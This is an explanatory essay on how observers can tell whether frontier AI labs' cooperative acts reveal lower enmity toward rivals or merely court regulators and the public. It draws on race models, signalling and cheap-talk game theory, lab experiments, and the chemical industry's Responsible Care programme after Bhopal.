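# Telling signals meant for regulators and the public from signals meant for rival AI developers

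## Enmity, signals and the people watching

Frontier developers, also called labs, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. They compete for customers, staff and capital, but they sometimes cooperate by testing each other's models, sharing security findings or signing the same pledge. Observers often read this cooperation as a sign that the companies have become less hostile to one another. It is evidence of that only if a still-hostile company would have been less likely to do the same thing. Governments, customers, investors and potential recruits see much of this cooperation, and any of them may reward a company for it even if the company is still hostile to its rivals.

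At a briefing in Washington on 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company was working on safety with its top competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lehane was in the city to meet lawmakers, and the other two companies had not yet commented, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). His statement shows that OpenAI wanted people in Washington to hear this, but it is much less clear what it shows about how OpenAI regards Anthropic. Answering that question requires a more exact notion of hostility than the everyday one.

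### Enmity in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) represent hostility between developers as a number in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams.

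Enmity (e) is how much a team loses, in its own view, when a rival wins instead, whatever else happens. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Enmity need not involve dislike. A chief executive who likes the people at a rival lab may still have an enmity near 1, out of a belief that the winner will take the whole market or that the rival would use its victory badly.

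Higher enmity makes teams skimp on safety, and the simplest version of the model, in which no team knows anyone's capability, shows why. Suppose all teams work at the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and one of them lowers its own level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. Against this stands the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The team has no reason to cut further once the gain and the loss are equal, and that happens at

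s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1. For two teams and μ = 0.5, an enmity of 1 gives s = 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. Halve the enmity and the chance falls to 50%. At e = 0.25 it is zero.

A variant of the model shows why a developer would want to estimate its rival's enmity. Suppose every team knows every team's capability, the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, and the runner-up's enmity is e. If the leader works at safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by working at s − Δ or below. Overtaking gets it at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gets it s(1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake as long as es ≤ Δ. The leader can therefore work at a safety level of up to Δ/e. With an illustrative lead of 0.2, that level is 0.8 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 if it is 1. A leader that overestimates the runner-up's enmity gives up precautions unnecessarily. Brundage,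 in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, makes the related practical point that playing safe is easier for a developer that knows others are doing so. The estimate also matters to governments because it bears on whether companies will hold back without a law.

Nobody can observe e directly, and conduct is a poor guide to it. In the formula above, doubling μ, the degree to which success depends on skill rather than risk-taking, raises safety as much as halving e does. An outsider who sees two labs become more careful therefore cannot tell from that alone whether μ rose or e fell. A lab may also look relaxed about its rivals because it is ahead of them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were lagging showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option, and participants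 also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Observers take these same acts as signs that enmity has already fallen. But cooperation could lower enmity over time even if it wasn't evidence of low enmity when it began.

### Signals and their cost

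A signal is an act or statement, intended or not, that changes what others believe about the sender's aims or abilities. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) treats everything a company visibly does, says or leaves unsaid as a possible signal.

A job applicant who writes in a cover letter that they are hard-working is engaging in cheap talk, a statement that takes no real effort to make and commits the sender to nothing. A lazy applicant can write the same line. Another applicant has finished a demanding two-year evening course while holding down a job. Most lazy people would have dropped out, so the certificate tells the employer something about the applicant even if the course has no bearing on the work. The certificate is a costly signal, one that would be too burdensome for a sender with other aims (here, an easy life). *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, which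 follows the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work, attributes the credibility of applicants' signals to this difference in the knowledge and effort they require, and warns that generative AI is making such signals far easier to produce.

A signal is informative when it costs some senders more than others. Even a very expensive signal can be uninformative if it costs every sender the same, or if someone else reimburses the sender.

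The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 report, *Decoding Intentions*. Its definition is a little different: a costly signal is one for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. The report describes four mechanisms, which come from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

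- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment before some audience, such as a promise to test its models, and would suffer for breaking it.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the outset, for instance by building large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender goes on paying in the future, as with continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can recover the outlay later, depending on what it does. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is CSET's example.

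These mechanisms help show whether to believe a promise, but they do not settle why the sender made it. A company that has tied its hands may keep its word only because breaking it would be embarrassing, and may feel as much enmity as ever towards the rival that benefits. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure other countries about its use of AI, Patell and Guest (2026) similarly distinguish conveying information about one's intentions from changing one's own incentives. They note that a single act, such as mobilising troops in a crisis, can do both.

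### Audiences

An audience is any party whose response to an act matters to whoever performs it, and a large AI company has at least eight audiences.

| Audience | What it can give | What it can withhold or do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Matching restraint, shared findings | Speed up, hire staff away |
| Legislators | Favourable statutes, antitrust exemptions | Strict rules, liability |
| Agencies | Contracts, freedom to release a model | Restrict access, investigate |
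| Customers | Revenue, usage | Move to a competitor |
| Investors | Capital for chips and data centres | Refuse the next round |
| Recruits | Scarce skills | Join another lab |
| Current staff | Work, loyalty | Resign, speak out |
| The public | Tolerance, goodwill | Boycott, press legislators to act |

Some of these powers are considerable. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred non-US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a day later Anthropic suspended access for all users. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it. A company in that position has a strong reason to look responsible to the Commerce Department, regardless of its view of OpenAI.

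One act can also send different signals to different audiences. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, points out that the announcement both alerted defenders to a hazard and showed competitors what Anthropic could build. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", implying that its real audience was the market.

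Companies also send more than one signal at a time, which CSET calls multivalent signalling. It finds that these signals can reinforce or contradict one another. Compatible messages from government and industry leaders can make a commitment more credible. As an example of contradictory signals, CSET's report cites the "system card" on the model's risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers thought well of the card, but it did poorly as a wider sign of commitment to safety because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it. That release was not meant as a message about safety, but it led competitors to hurry their own safety reviews to catch up. The report contrasts this with Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot, Claude.

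Audiences misread signals for ordinary reasons. CSET warns that officials may lack the context to judge a capability in an unfamiliar area of technology, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other industries and countries. Some signals are also costly by accident. When the US government promotes "democratic AI", it risks a breach with partners who do not share those values, as well as charges of hypocrisy. CSET still concludes that signals are necessary despite the noise. The noise makes enmity harder to estimate, because a legislator, a recruit and a rival may each draw a different conclusion from the same announcement, and the company may have cared about only one of those audiences.

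### Three explanations and two errors

A company may do something cooperative towards a rival because its enmity is lower than observers had thought, meaning that it now minds less if the rival wins. People usually hope for this explanation. Even if it is correct, it may not stay correct, because the people in charge change and so do their aims, as Patell and Guest observe of states.

Or an outside audience may be rewarding the act. A legislator who sees companies policing themselves may drop a bill, and a worried researcher may take a job at one of them. This need not involve deceit, and the act may do real good. But the post *anthropic did not call for a pause on ai* accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of courting several opposing audiences with vague public statements that commit the companies to nothing concrete.

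A shared interest may also have grown while enmity has stayed the same. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, much as a nuclear accident can turn the public against every reactor. Rivals who would gladly bankrupt each other can still both want to prevent that. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled this with two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at a constant rate, β, which roughly represents enmity here.

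When the risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms deliberately slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In between, both are possible, so one pair of firms could race while an identical pair facing the same risk paces, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Neither firm minds the other's success any less as the risk rises.

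The three explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different forecasts of how long cooperation will last. Cooperation based on an outside reward is likely to lapse when the audience loses interest, and cooperation based on a common danger is at risk when the danger seems to pass. Cooperation based on low enmity could continue after both of these changes.

The common error, then, is to treat an act as evidence of lower enmity when an outside reward or a larger shared interest would also explain it. If a company with high enmity would have been just as likely to act that way, observers should not change their estimate of its enmity, though the company may still be sincere.

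The opposite error is to dismiss a real signal to rivals because the public also heard it. Rivals hear public promises too, and may find them more reassuring than private ones because outsiders will notice if the company breaks them. Companies may also have talked privately before a public announcement. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for coordination. Anyone who dismissed the Washington briefing as meant only for lawmakers would have overlooked those talks, although the talks are as consistent with a shared interest as with lower enmity.

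Suspicion of this kind can also reinforce itself. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht argues that sceptics discount Anthropic's warnings because the company has an incentive to release its most worrying findings, and that their doubt then gives the company a reason to release even more alarming ones. Leicht thinks it hardly matters whether Anthropic actually exaggerates. A rival that discounts everything said in public would likewise miss a sincere offer of restraint, and the race model implies that it would then cut precautions it could have kept.

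## How a second audience changes what an act reveals

How far a rival should discount a public act depends on how much other audiences would reward a hostile lab for it. Game theorists model such problems by giving the sender a "type" that the sender knows and the audience does not. Here the sender is a lab, and its type is either low or high enmity. An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody gains by acting differently, given what everyone else does and believes. In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently, so the act reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so the act reveals nothing about type. In a semi-separating equilibrium, one type might always perform the act while the other does so only some of the time.

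The likelihood ratio measures how much an act reveals. It is the probability of the act if the sender has low enmity, divided by its probability if the sender has high enmity. An observer multiplies their prior odds that the sender has low enmity by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and sees an act that is four times as probable from a low-enmity lab should move to odds of four to one, which is a belief of 0.8. If the ratio is 1, the belief doesn't change, even if the act is admirable.

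### One act in front of a rival and a government

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to do something that helps a rival. The lab's enmity toward the rival is equally likely to be low or high. Acting lowers a low-enmity lab's payoff by 2 and a high-enmity lab's by 5, because the help makes the rival's success a little more likely and the high-enmity lab minds that more. The rival will slow its own work, which is worth 3 to the lab, only if it thinks the probability of low enmity is at least 0.7. A government that cannot tell the two types apart pays g to any lab that acts. A lab that does not act gets nothing.

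With no government reward, a low-enmity lab that acts and persuades the rival gets 3 at a cost of 2. A high-enmity lab would get the same 3 at a cost of 5, so it doesn't act. The same holds for any government reward g below 2, because the high-enmity lab's net payoff, g + 3 − 5, is still negative. Since only a low-enmity lab acts, the rival is right to take the act as proof of low enmity. Its belief that the lab has low enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, and the likelihood ratio is infinite.

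The same condition appears in Spence's model of job applicants, where education separates able workers from less able ones if the extra wage lies between the two groups' costs of education. Here the total reward, g + 3, must lie between 2 and 5. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that a pooling equilibrium also survives in this range. In that equilibrium no lab would act, because the rival would not take a cooperative act as evidence of low enmity, and g alone does not cover the low-enmity lab's cost. But the rival would be reasoning badly, because a high-enmity lab would lose by acting even if the rival gave it the best possible response, so an unexpected act must have come from a low-enmity lab. Economists call this argument the Intuitive Criterion.

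Once g passes 2, the high-enmity lab would gain by imitating the low-enmity one, but it cannot do so every time. If it did, the act would leave the rival's belief at 0.5, the rival would not slow down, and the lab would give up 5 for a reward of less than 5. The lab also cannot always refrain, because the rival would then trust the act completely and imitation would benefit the lab. So the lab acts some of the time, with probability h, and the rival slows down some of the time, with probability x.

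Each side mixes only if it is indifferent between its options, and this gives both numbers. The rival's belief after the act is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5h) = 1 / (1 + h),

which equals 0.7 when h = 3/7. The high-enmity lab gains g + 3x − 5 by acting, which equals zero when x = (5 − g)/3. At g = 3, then, the high-enmity lab acts with probability 3/7, the rival's belief after the act is 0.7, and the rival slows with probability 2/3. The low-enmity lab always acts, since it earns 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, or about 2.3.

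If g is above 5, the government's reward covers even the high-enmity lab's cost. Both types then act whatever the rival does, so the rival's belief stays at 0.5 and it never slows.

| Government's reward | High-enmity lab acts | Likelihood ratio | Rival's belief after the act | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Never | Infinite | 1 | Always |
| Between 2 and 5 | With probability 3/7 | 7/3 | 0.7 | With probability (5 − g)/3 |
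| Above 5 | Always | 1 | 0.5 | Never |

The low-enmity lab acts in every row, with the same motives. The meaning of its act changes because the high-enmity lab's behaviour changes. Both boundaries come from the high-enmity lab's payoffs. The upper one, 5, is its cost, and the lower one, 2, is that cost minus the 3 it would gain from the rival's restraint. (The low-enmity lab's cost is also 2, but that is a coincidence.) An observer therefore needs to estimate how much of a hostile lab's cost the outside rewards would cover.

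The types can also value the reward differently. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) distinguishes signals that work because the types face different costs from those that work because they expect different benefits. Here, the difference in benefits may make the signal less reliable. A government contract that would help a lab beat its rivals is probably worth more to a hostile lab than to a friendly one. If so, a smaller contract will be enough to make the hostile lab start imitating the friendly one.

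When the reward g is between 2 and 5, raising it changes how the rival responds to a cooperative act, but not how often labs act or what the rival believes when they do. As g rises from 2.5 to 4.5, the probability that the rival slows falls from 5/6 to 1/6. An official who counted cooperative acts and asked the rival for its opinion of the lab would notice no change, even though the government's money had removed most of the restraint those acts used to produce.

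Ding finds a similar pattern in a model of safety warnings, where a rival tries to work out how advanced the sender is. Over a range of values, a subsidy for publishing warnings produces more of them and makes each one more likely to provoke the rival to accelerate, but the rival's belief about the sender's progress does not change. The belief is constant because the rival has a single threshold at which it changes its behaviour. When Ding lets rivals differ in their costs of accelerating, the belief also changes, but by less than it would if their behaviour were fixed. A similar spread of thresholds in the example above would make the belief fall gradually as g rose, instead of holding at 0.7 and then dropping.

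The likelihood ratio also depends on how suspicious the rival was beforehand. If the rival started with a belief of 0.2, a high-enmity lab would act only about 11% of the time for a reward between 2 and 5, and the ratio would be about 9.3. The rival's belief after the act would again be 0.7. A high-enmity lab imitates less when its audience is harder to convince, so the same act with the same costs can be stronger evidence in a more suspicious industry.

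### Refusals, and audiences that punish

When g is above 5, the rival could learn only from a refusal. Nobody refuses in the model as it stands, so the arithmetic doesn't determine what the rival would believe after one. But at g = 6, a low-enmity lab would lose 4 by refusing and a high-enmity lab only 1. If payoffs vary slightly from lab to lab, the few that refuse will tend to have high enmity. Suppose that 10% of high-enmity labs refuse and no low-enmity lab does. A refusal then proves high enmity, while the act raises the rival's belief that the lab has low enmity only from 0.5 to about 0.53. Real labs may also refuse for reasons this example leaves out, such as thinking the act useless.

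So far the outside audience has only rewarded the act, but it may also include customers who dislike the act, perhaps because they fear slower products, and who punish any lab that performs it by 2. With g = 3, the net outside reward is then 1. A high-enmity lab would get 1 + 3 − 5 = −1 from acting, so it does not act. A low-enmity lab gets 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 and acts. The act separates the types again, so the rival's belief rises from 0.7 to 1, and the rival slows every time instead of two times in three.

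The low-enmity lab now gains 2 instead of 3, but its act is more convincing. An observer who looked only at the government's reward would underestimate how convincing it is. However, if the government offers no reward and customers still take away 2, even a low-enmity lab would be worse off acting, because it would lose 4 in total and gain only 3. Neither type would then act, so observers could learn nothing about a lab's enmity from its failure to cooperate. Outside audiences can make an act uninformative by rewarding or punishing it too heavily.

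### When both audiences draw conclusions

The government in this example pays without considering what the act reveals. Investors usually do consider it, which makes the problem harder. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm that knows more about its prospects than anyone else and has to choose how to finance itself. Investors see the financing contract, but so does another uninformed party, such as a competing firm. The competitor's response to the contract affects the firm's profit.

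Earlier work had focused on separating equilibria, in which investors can infer how good the firm's prospects are from its choice of financing. Gertner and his co-authors found that when a competitor is also watching, often all the reasonable equilibria are pooling. Their main result is that the reasonable equilibria maximise the firm's expected gross profit, averaged over its possible types.

Investors who compete with one another only break even on average. If they learn which firms are strong, they offer strong firms better terms and weak firms worse ones, which moves money between the two types without changing the total. The competitor's response does change the total. Suppose it would attack a firm it knew was strong but go only slightly easier on one it knew was weak. Firms then do better on average if the contract reveals nothing, so investors learn less because of a competitor they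 don't deal with.

Either audience can therefore learn less from a lab's act because of the other. A rival may learn little because a government was rewarding the act, and a government may learn little because the lab was trying to influence its rival.

### Talk with two listeners

Labs also engage in cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a rival can learn more from a public statement than from a private one, even if the lab is hostile and would say whatever suited it.

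In their model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in, but two listeners do not. Each listener chooses between two actions, one of which is right for her in each state. Nobody can check the sender's claims, and the sender's payoff depends on what each listener does. Let v₁ and v₂ be the sender's gains in states 1 and 2 when the first listener takes the right action instead of the wrong one. Let w₁ and w₂ be the sender's gains when the second listener does so. A negative number means the sender would prefer to mislead that listener in that state.

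Honest private talk with the first of these listeners is possible only if neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and the same goes for w₁ and w₂ with the other. In public one message reaches both, so the sender cannot deceive one listener without deceiving the other. Honest public talk therefore requires only that the sums are not negative:

v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0.

There is always a pooling equilibrium as well, in which the listeners ignore whatever the sender says.

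In one example, a lab knows whether it will hold back or race, but it always wants its rival to think it will hold back. Honesty with the rival is therefore worth 3 to the lab if it will hold back and −3 if it will race, so the rival should ignore its private assurances. A government agency offers one contract that suits cautious labs and another that suits fast ones. The lab wants the contract that fits its real plans, so honesty with the agency is worth 1 if it will hold back and 4 if it will race. When the lab speaks publicly, both audiences hear the same claim, and honesty is worth 3 + 1 = 4 if it will hold back and −3 + 4 = 1 if it will race. Both totals are positive, so the lab tells the truth in public and the rival can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

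Now suppose honesty with the agency is worth only 2 to a lab that will race. Its total is then −1, so it would lie in public. In this case, called subversion, the agency also learns nothing from the public statement, although the lab would have been honest with it in private. The relationship that matters more to the lab when it is tempted to lie determines whether the rival's presence stops it from being honest with the agency or the agency's presence keeps it honest with the rival.

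Public talk can be honest even when private talk with either listener would be worthless, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that deals with both bond-raters and a union. The firm wants the raters to think it is profitable and the union to think it is poor, so neither should believe what it says in private. Its public claims may be credible, because a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other. The two remaining cases are full communication, in which the sender has no reason to lie to anyone, and no communication, in which honest talk is impossible in any setting.

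In this model, a sender that would be honest with each listener privately will also be honest with both publicly, because two non-negative numbers have a non-negative sum. This result depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed the sender three types and found cases of "mutual subversion", in which the sender can credibly tell each listener something in private but can tell them nothing credible in public. McLean's example is someone explaining a plan to two potential sponsors who share the aim but have opposite views about how to carry it out. A lab proposing joint restraint to a safety-minded regulator and a growth-minded one might be in that position.

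A sender may also choose to reveal nothing even when honest public talk is possible. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to award and two candidates. If each candidate would stay for an even chance at the promotion, the boss keeps both by not revealing the choice, whereas any credible announcement would lose one. A lab that stays vague about its attitude to a rival may similarly be trying to avoid losing either audience, so its vagueness is weak evidence of hostility.

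A sender's choice to speak publicly or privately can also be informative. Farrell and Gibbons ask what a listener should infer from hearing in private something that the sender could have said in public, but leave the question open. McLean adds a stage at which the sender chooses the setting, and finds that listeners can sometimes learn about the sender from that choice, before any message arrives. Private messages are not always more sincere than public ones. In the case of one-sided discipline above, the private assurance was worthless. Farrell and Gibbons do think, however, that if every statement in treaty talks were public, little might remain except posturing.

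### Partial honesty, and mixing public with private

With only two states, a sender reveals either everything or nothing. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) makes the state a number between 0 and 1, so messages can be partly informative. The sender wants both listeners to choose an action equal to the state. Each listener wants to choose the state plus a personal bias, b. A listener with a bias of 0 shares the sender's aims, but one with a large bias will overreact or underreact to whatever the sender reveals, which gives the sender a reason to distort the truth.

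A sender speaking privately treats each listener as if the other did not exist, while a sender speaking publicly behaves as if addressing a single listener whose bias is the average of the two. In the simplest version, where every state is equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error, messages convey no information once the bias (the listener's own in private, the average in public) reaches 1/4 in either direction.

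Suppose one listener has a bias of 0 and the other a bias of 1/2. In private, the sender tells the unbiased listener everything and the biased one nothing. In public, the average bias is 1/4, so neither listener learns anything, which is subversion. If the biases are −1/2 and 1/2, private talk is useless with both listeners, but the average is 0, so the sender can announce the exact truth in public. Goltsman and Pavlov conclude that the sender does better in private when the average bias is large, and better in public when the average is small and the listeners' biases are far apart. On this account, a lab's public statements are most believable when its audiences want to push it in opposite directions, as a cautious regulator and an impatient investor might.

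Organisations usually make public announcements and then brief people separately. Goltsman and Pavlov show that combining the two can convey more than either method alone. In one of their examples, one listener has a bias of 0 relative to the sender and the other has a bias of 1/4. The sender first announces publicly whether the state is above or below about 0.73. If it is above, the sender then privately tells the unbiased listener the exact figure. If it is below, the sender tells that listener nothing more, even though their interests are identical.

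This silence keeps the public announcement honest. If the unbiased listener learned everything privately anyway, the announcement would matter only to the biased listener, and the sender would be free to slant it. The sender's expected loss with this arrangement is about 0.129, compared with 0.135 for the best purely public talk and 0.146 for the best purely private talk.

A government audience may not keep a lab's public statements honest, because officials may get full private briefings whatever the lab says in public. If they do, and they don't punish the deception itself, a misleading public statement does the lab no harm with them. A rival should then interpret the statement as if the rival were the only audience.

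### Do people behave this way?

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students in four sessions of twelve. A computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result only to the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". Each listener saw the message and chose one of two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs, with six different sets of payoffs, and then 20 rounds in groups of three, where one message went to two listeners. Roles and partners changed at random every round. Players earned between $24.80 and $33.20 each, including a $10 fee for turning up.

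Each two-listener game combined two of the one-listener games, so the researchers could measure the effect of adding a listener. The table gives the sender's gain from honesty with each listener, calculated from the payoffs. Where honest talk is impossible, theory predicts that messages will be uninformative and therefore true half of the time.

| Case | Sender's gain from honesty with each listener | True messages, each listener alone | True messages in public | Predicted in public |
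|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 10 and 25 | 97% and 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 25 and −15 | 96% and 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | −10 or 20, and 20 or −10, depending on the coin | 43% and 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 10 and −15 | 97% and 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | −15 and −20 | 72% and 63% | 56% | 50% |

In the mutual discipline case, senders who told the truth about half the time to either listener alone told it 94% of the time to both together. The five cases allow ten comparisons between a listener alone and the same listener with the other present, and the senders' behaviour fitted the theory in all ten. However, subversion was weaker than predicted, because many senders kept telling the truth when they had a reason not to.

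The listeners' behaviour fitted the theory in eight of the ten comparisons, but their mistakes are more relevant to rival labs. In the game of one-sided discipline, the listener the sender would have liked to deceive acted on the message only 17% of the time, although 92% of the messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these players looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener, whose presence was keeping the sender honest. In the subversion game, the listener with no conflict of interest believed the sender only 22% of the time. The theory predicts distrust there, but 80% of the messages were true, so a listener who believed them all would have done much better.

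In both games these listeners were too suspicious of a public message, but the other listener's presence seems to have caused the distrust only in the subversion game. Mistakes became less common with practice, and fell fastest in the games that were hardest to understand. A company with a policy staff might do better than a student in a 90-minute session, but it gets far fewer rounds to learn from.

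Other experiments give less support to the theory. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) also found that public talk disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts, and that people reasoned less deeply about one another when communication was public. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, the sender played an established firm with a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. The listeners learned true information from the messages but did not use it well when deciding whether to enter the market, possibly because they were too cautious. A second audience therefore does seem to discipline senders, but a rival may not notice this or act on it.

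### Outsiders as enforcers

In the worked example, the rival cares about enmity because it has no other guide to how the lab will behave later. A promise that somebody else enforces gives it another. Suppose a lab promises a regulator that it will test every new model for some months before release. Breaking the promise would be worth 4 to a high-enmity lab and 1 to a low-enmity lab. The regulator catches 80% of offenders and fines them 6, so the expected fine is 4.8. Both types keep the promise because the expected fine is more than either would gain by breaking it.

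If both types also make the promise, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the rival's belief about enmity stays at 0.5. But the rival can now count on the testing period from either type, and if that assurance was why it wanted evidence of low enmity, it can safely slow down. If the regulator's detection rate falls to 50%, the expected fine drops to 3 and a high-enmity lab will cheat, so the rival is back to even odds that the lab will keep its promise.

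Animals provide a parallel. *How online misinformation works* (2025) describes sparrows whose plumage carries a "badge" of dominance. Other birds may harass, fight or exclude a sparrow whose badge turns out to be misleading. These penalties for false signals keep the badge honest, so it does not have to be hard to produce.

Penalties of this kind generally have to be larger than costs that everyone bears at the outset, because a bluffer may escape them. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) models a defender who wants to scare off a challenger. A bluff succeeds with probability F and gains the bluffer ω. If it fails, the bluffer incurs a penalty s. Bluffing is unprofitable only if s is at least Fω/(1 − F). If bluffs work 80% of the time, the penalty has to be at least four times what the bluffer stands to gain.

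Patell and Guest raise two further difficulties for promises between states, and both apply to labs. First, the penalty for breaking a promise must exceed what even a very aggressive sender would expect to gain by breaking it. Otherwise, such a sender will promise restraint, wait until it is ahead and then renege. If powerful AI brought enormous wealth or power, a fine that looks severe today might then look trivial. Second, the enforcer must be willing to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

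A regulator could face the same temptation if the lab that broke its promise was the country's best hope of staying ahead. A domestic rival might still find the promise reassuring, since the regulator has less reason to favour one of its own companies over another. A foreign rival would have much weaker grounds for relying on it, even if the lab were equally hostile to both rivals and the promise were worded identically.

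## Two older cases: Responsible Care and the Soviet test moratorium

Observers have to judge a new act of cooperation before they know what the cooperating side will do next, but they can check older acts against what followed. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's joint safety programme, looked like rivals putting a common good ahead of competition, but later evidence mostly suggests that the companies were acting out of shared interest and under public scrutiny. American officials thought the Soviet Union's 1985 halt to nuclear tests was a show for Western voters. It partly was, but the Soviet government turned out to want restraint more than those officials had supposed.

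### Rivals with one reputation

On 3 December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans already had a poor opinion of chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls found that people did not distinguish one company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

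In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), the main US chemical trade association, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members committed to ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, the use and disposal of products, and relations with nearby communities.

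Responsible Care's codes prescribed activities, not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount, so a company could have complied with a reduction as small as using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The program didn't require outside verification, and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, since it often restricts how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. A company could therefore join without changing much, even if it cared about neither its rivals nor pollution.

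One of the association's stated aims was to help members demonstrate their improvements to "critical public audiences". Nash compared the environmental codes of several US trade associations and found that such codes appear only in industries that citizens and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of Responsible Care.

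Some of these outsiders could hurt every company at once. The US government could not work out which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to clean them up. After Bhopal, insurers grew wary of anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled that companies learned from Bhopal that even the best safety record would not protect them from someone else's accident.

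### What one company's accident cost the others

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King measured this effect in share prices. They searched newspapers for accidents at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and kept the 92 that had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal as too extreme. For each accident, they compared the share prices of other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all, over the next five days with the prices expected from the movement of the whole market.

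An accident that injured an average number of workers, about 3.5, lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and a death lowered it by another 2.6%. Other companies with a plant in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15%, and another 0.83% if a worker died. Investors evidently expected the damage to these companies from regulators, insurers and the public to outweigh the benefit of any customers they might win from the responsible company.

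The size of the loss to other companies changed over time:

| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same branch |
|---|---|
| 1980 to Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Bhopal to the end of 1989 | About 1.1% |
| 1990 to 2000, with Responsible Care | Negligible |

The harm might have faded simply because people forgot Bhopal. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and it explained nothing further. But only about 4% of their observations come from before Bhopal and about 17% from the years between Bhopal and the programme, so the comparison depends heavily on a few accidents.

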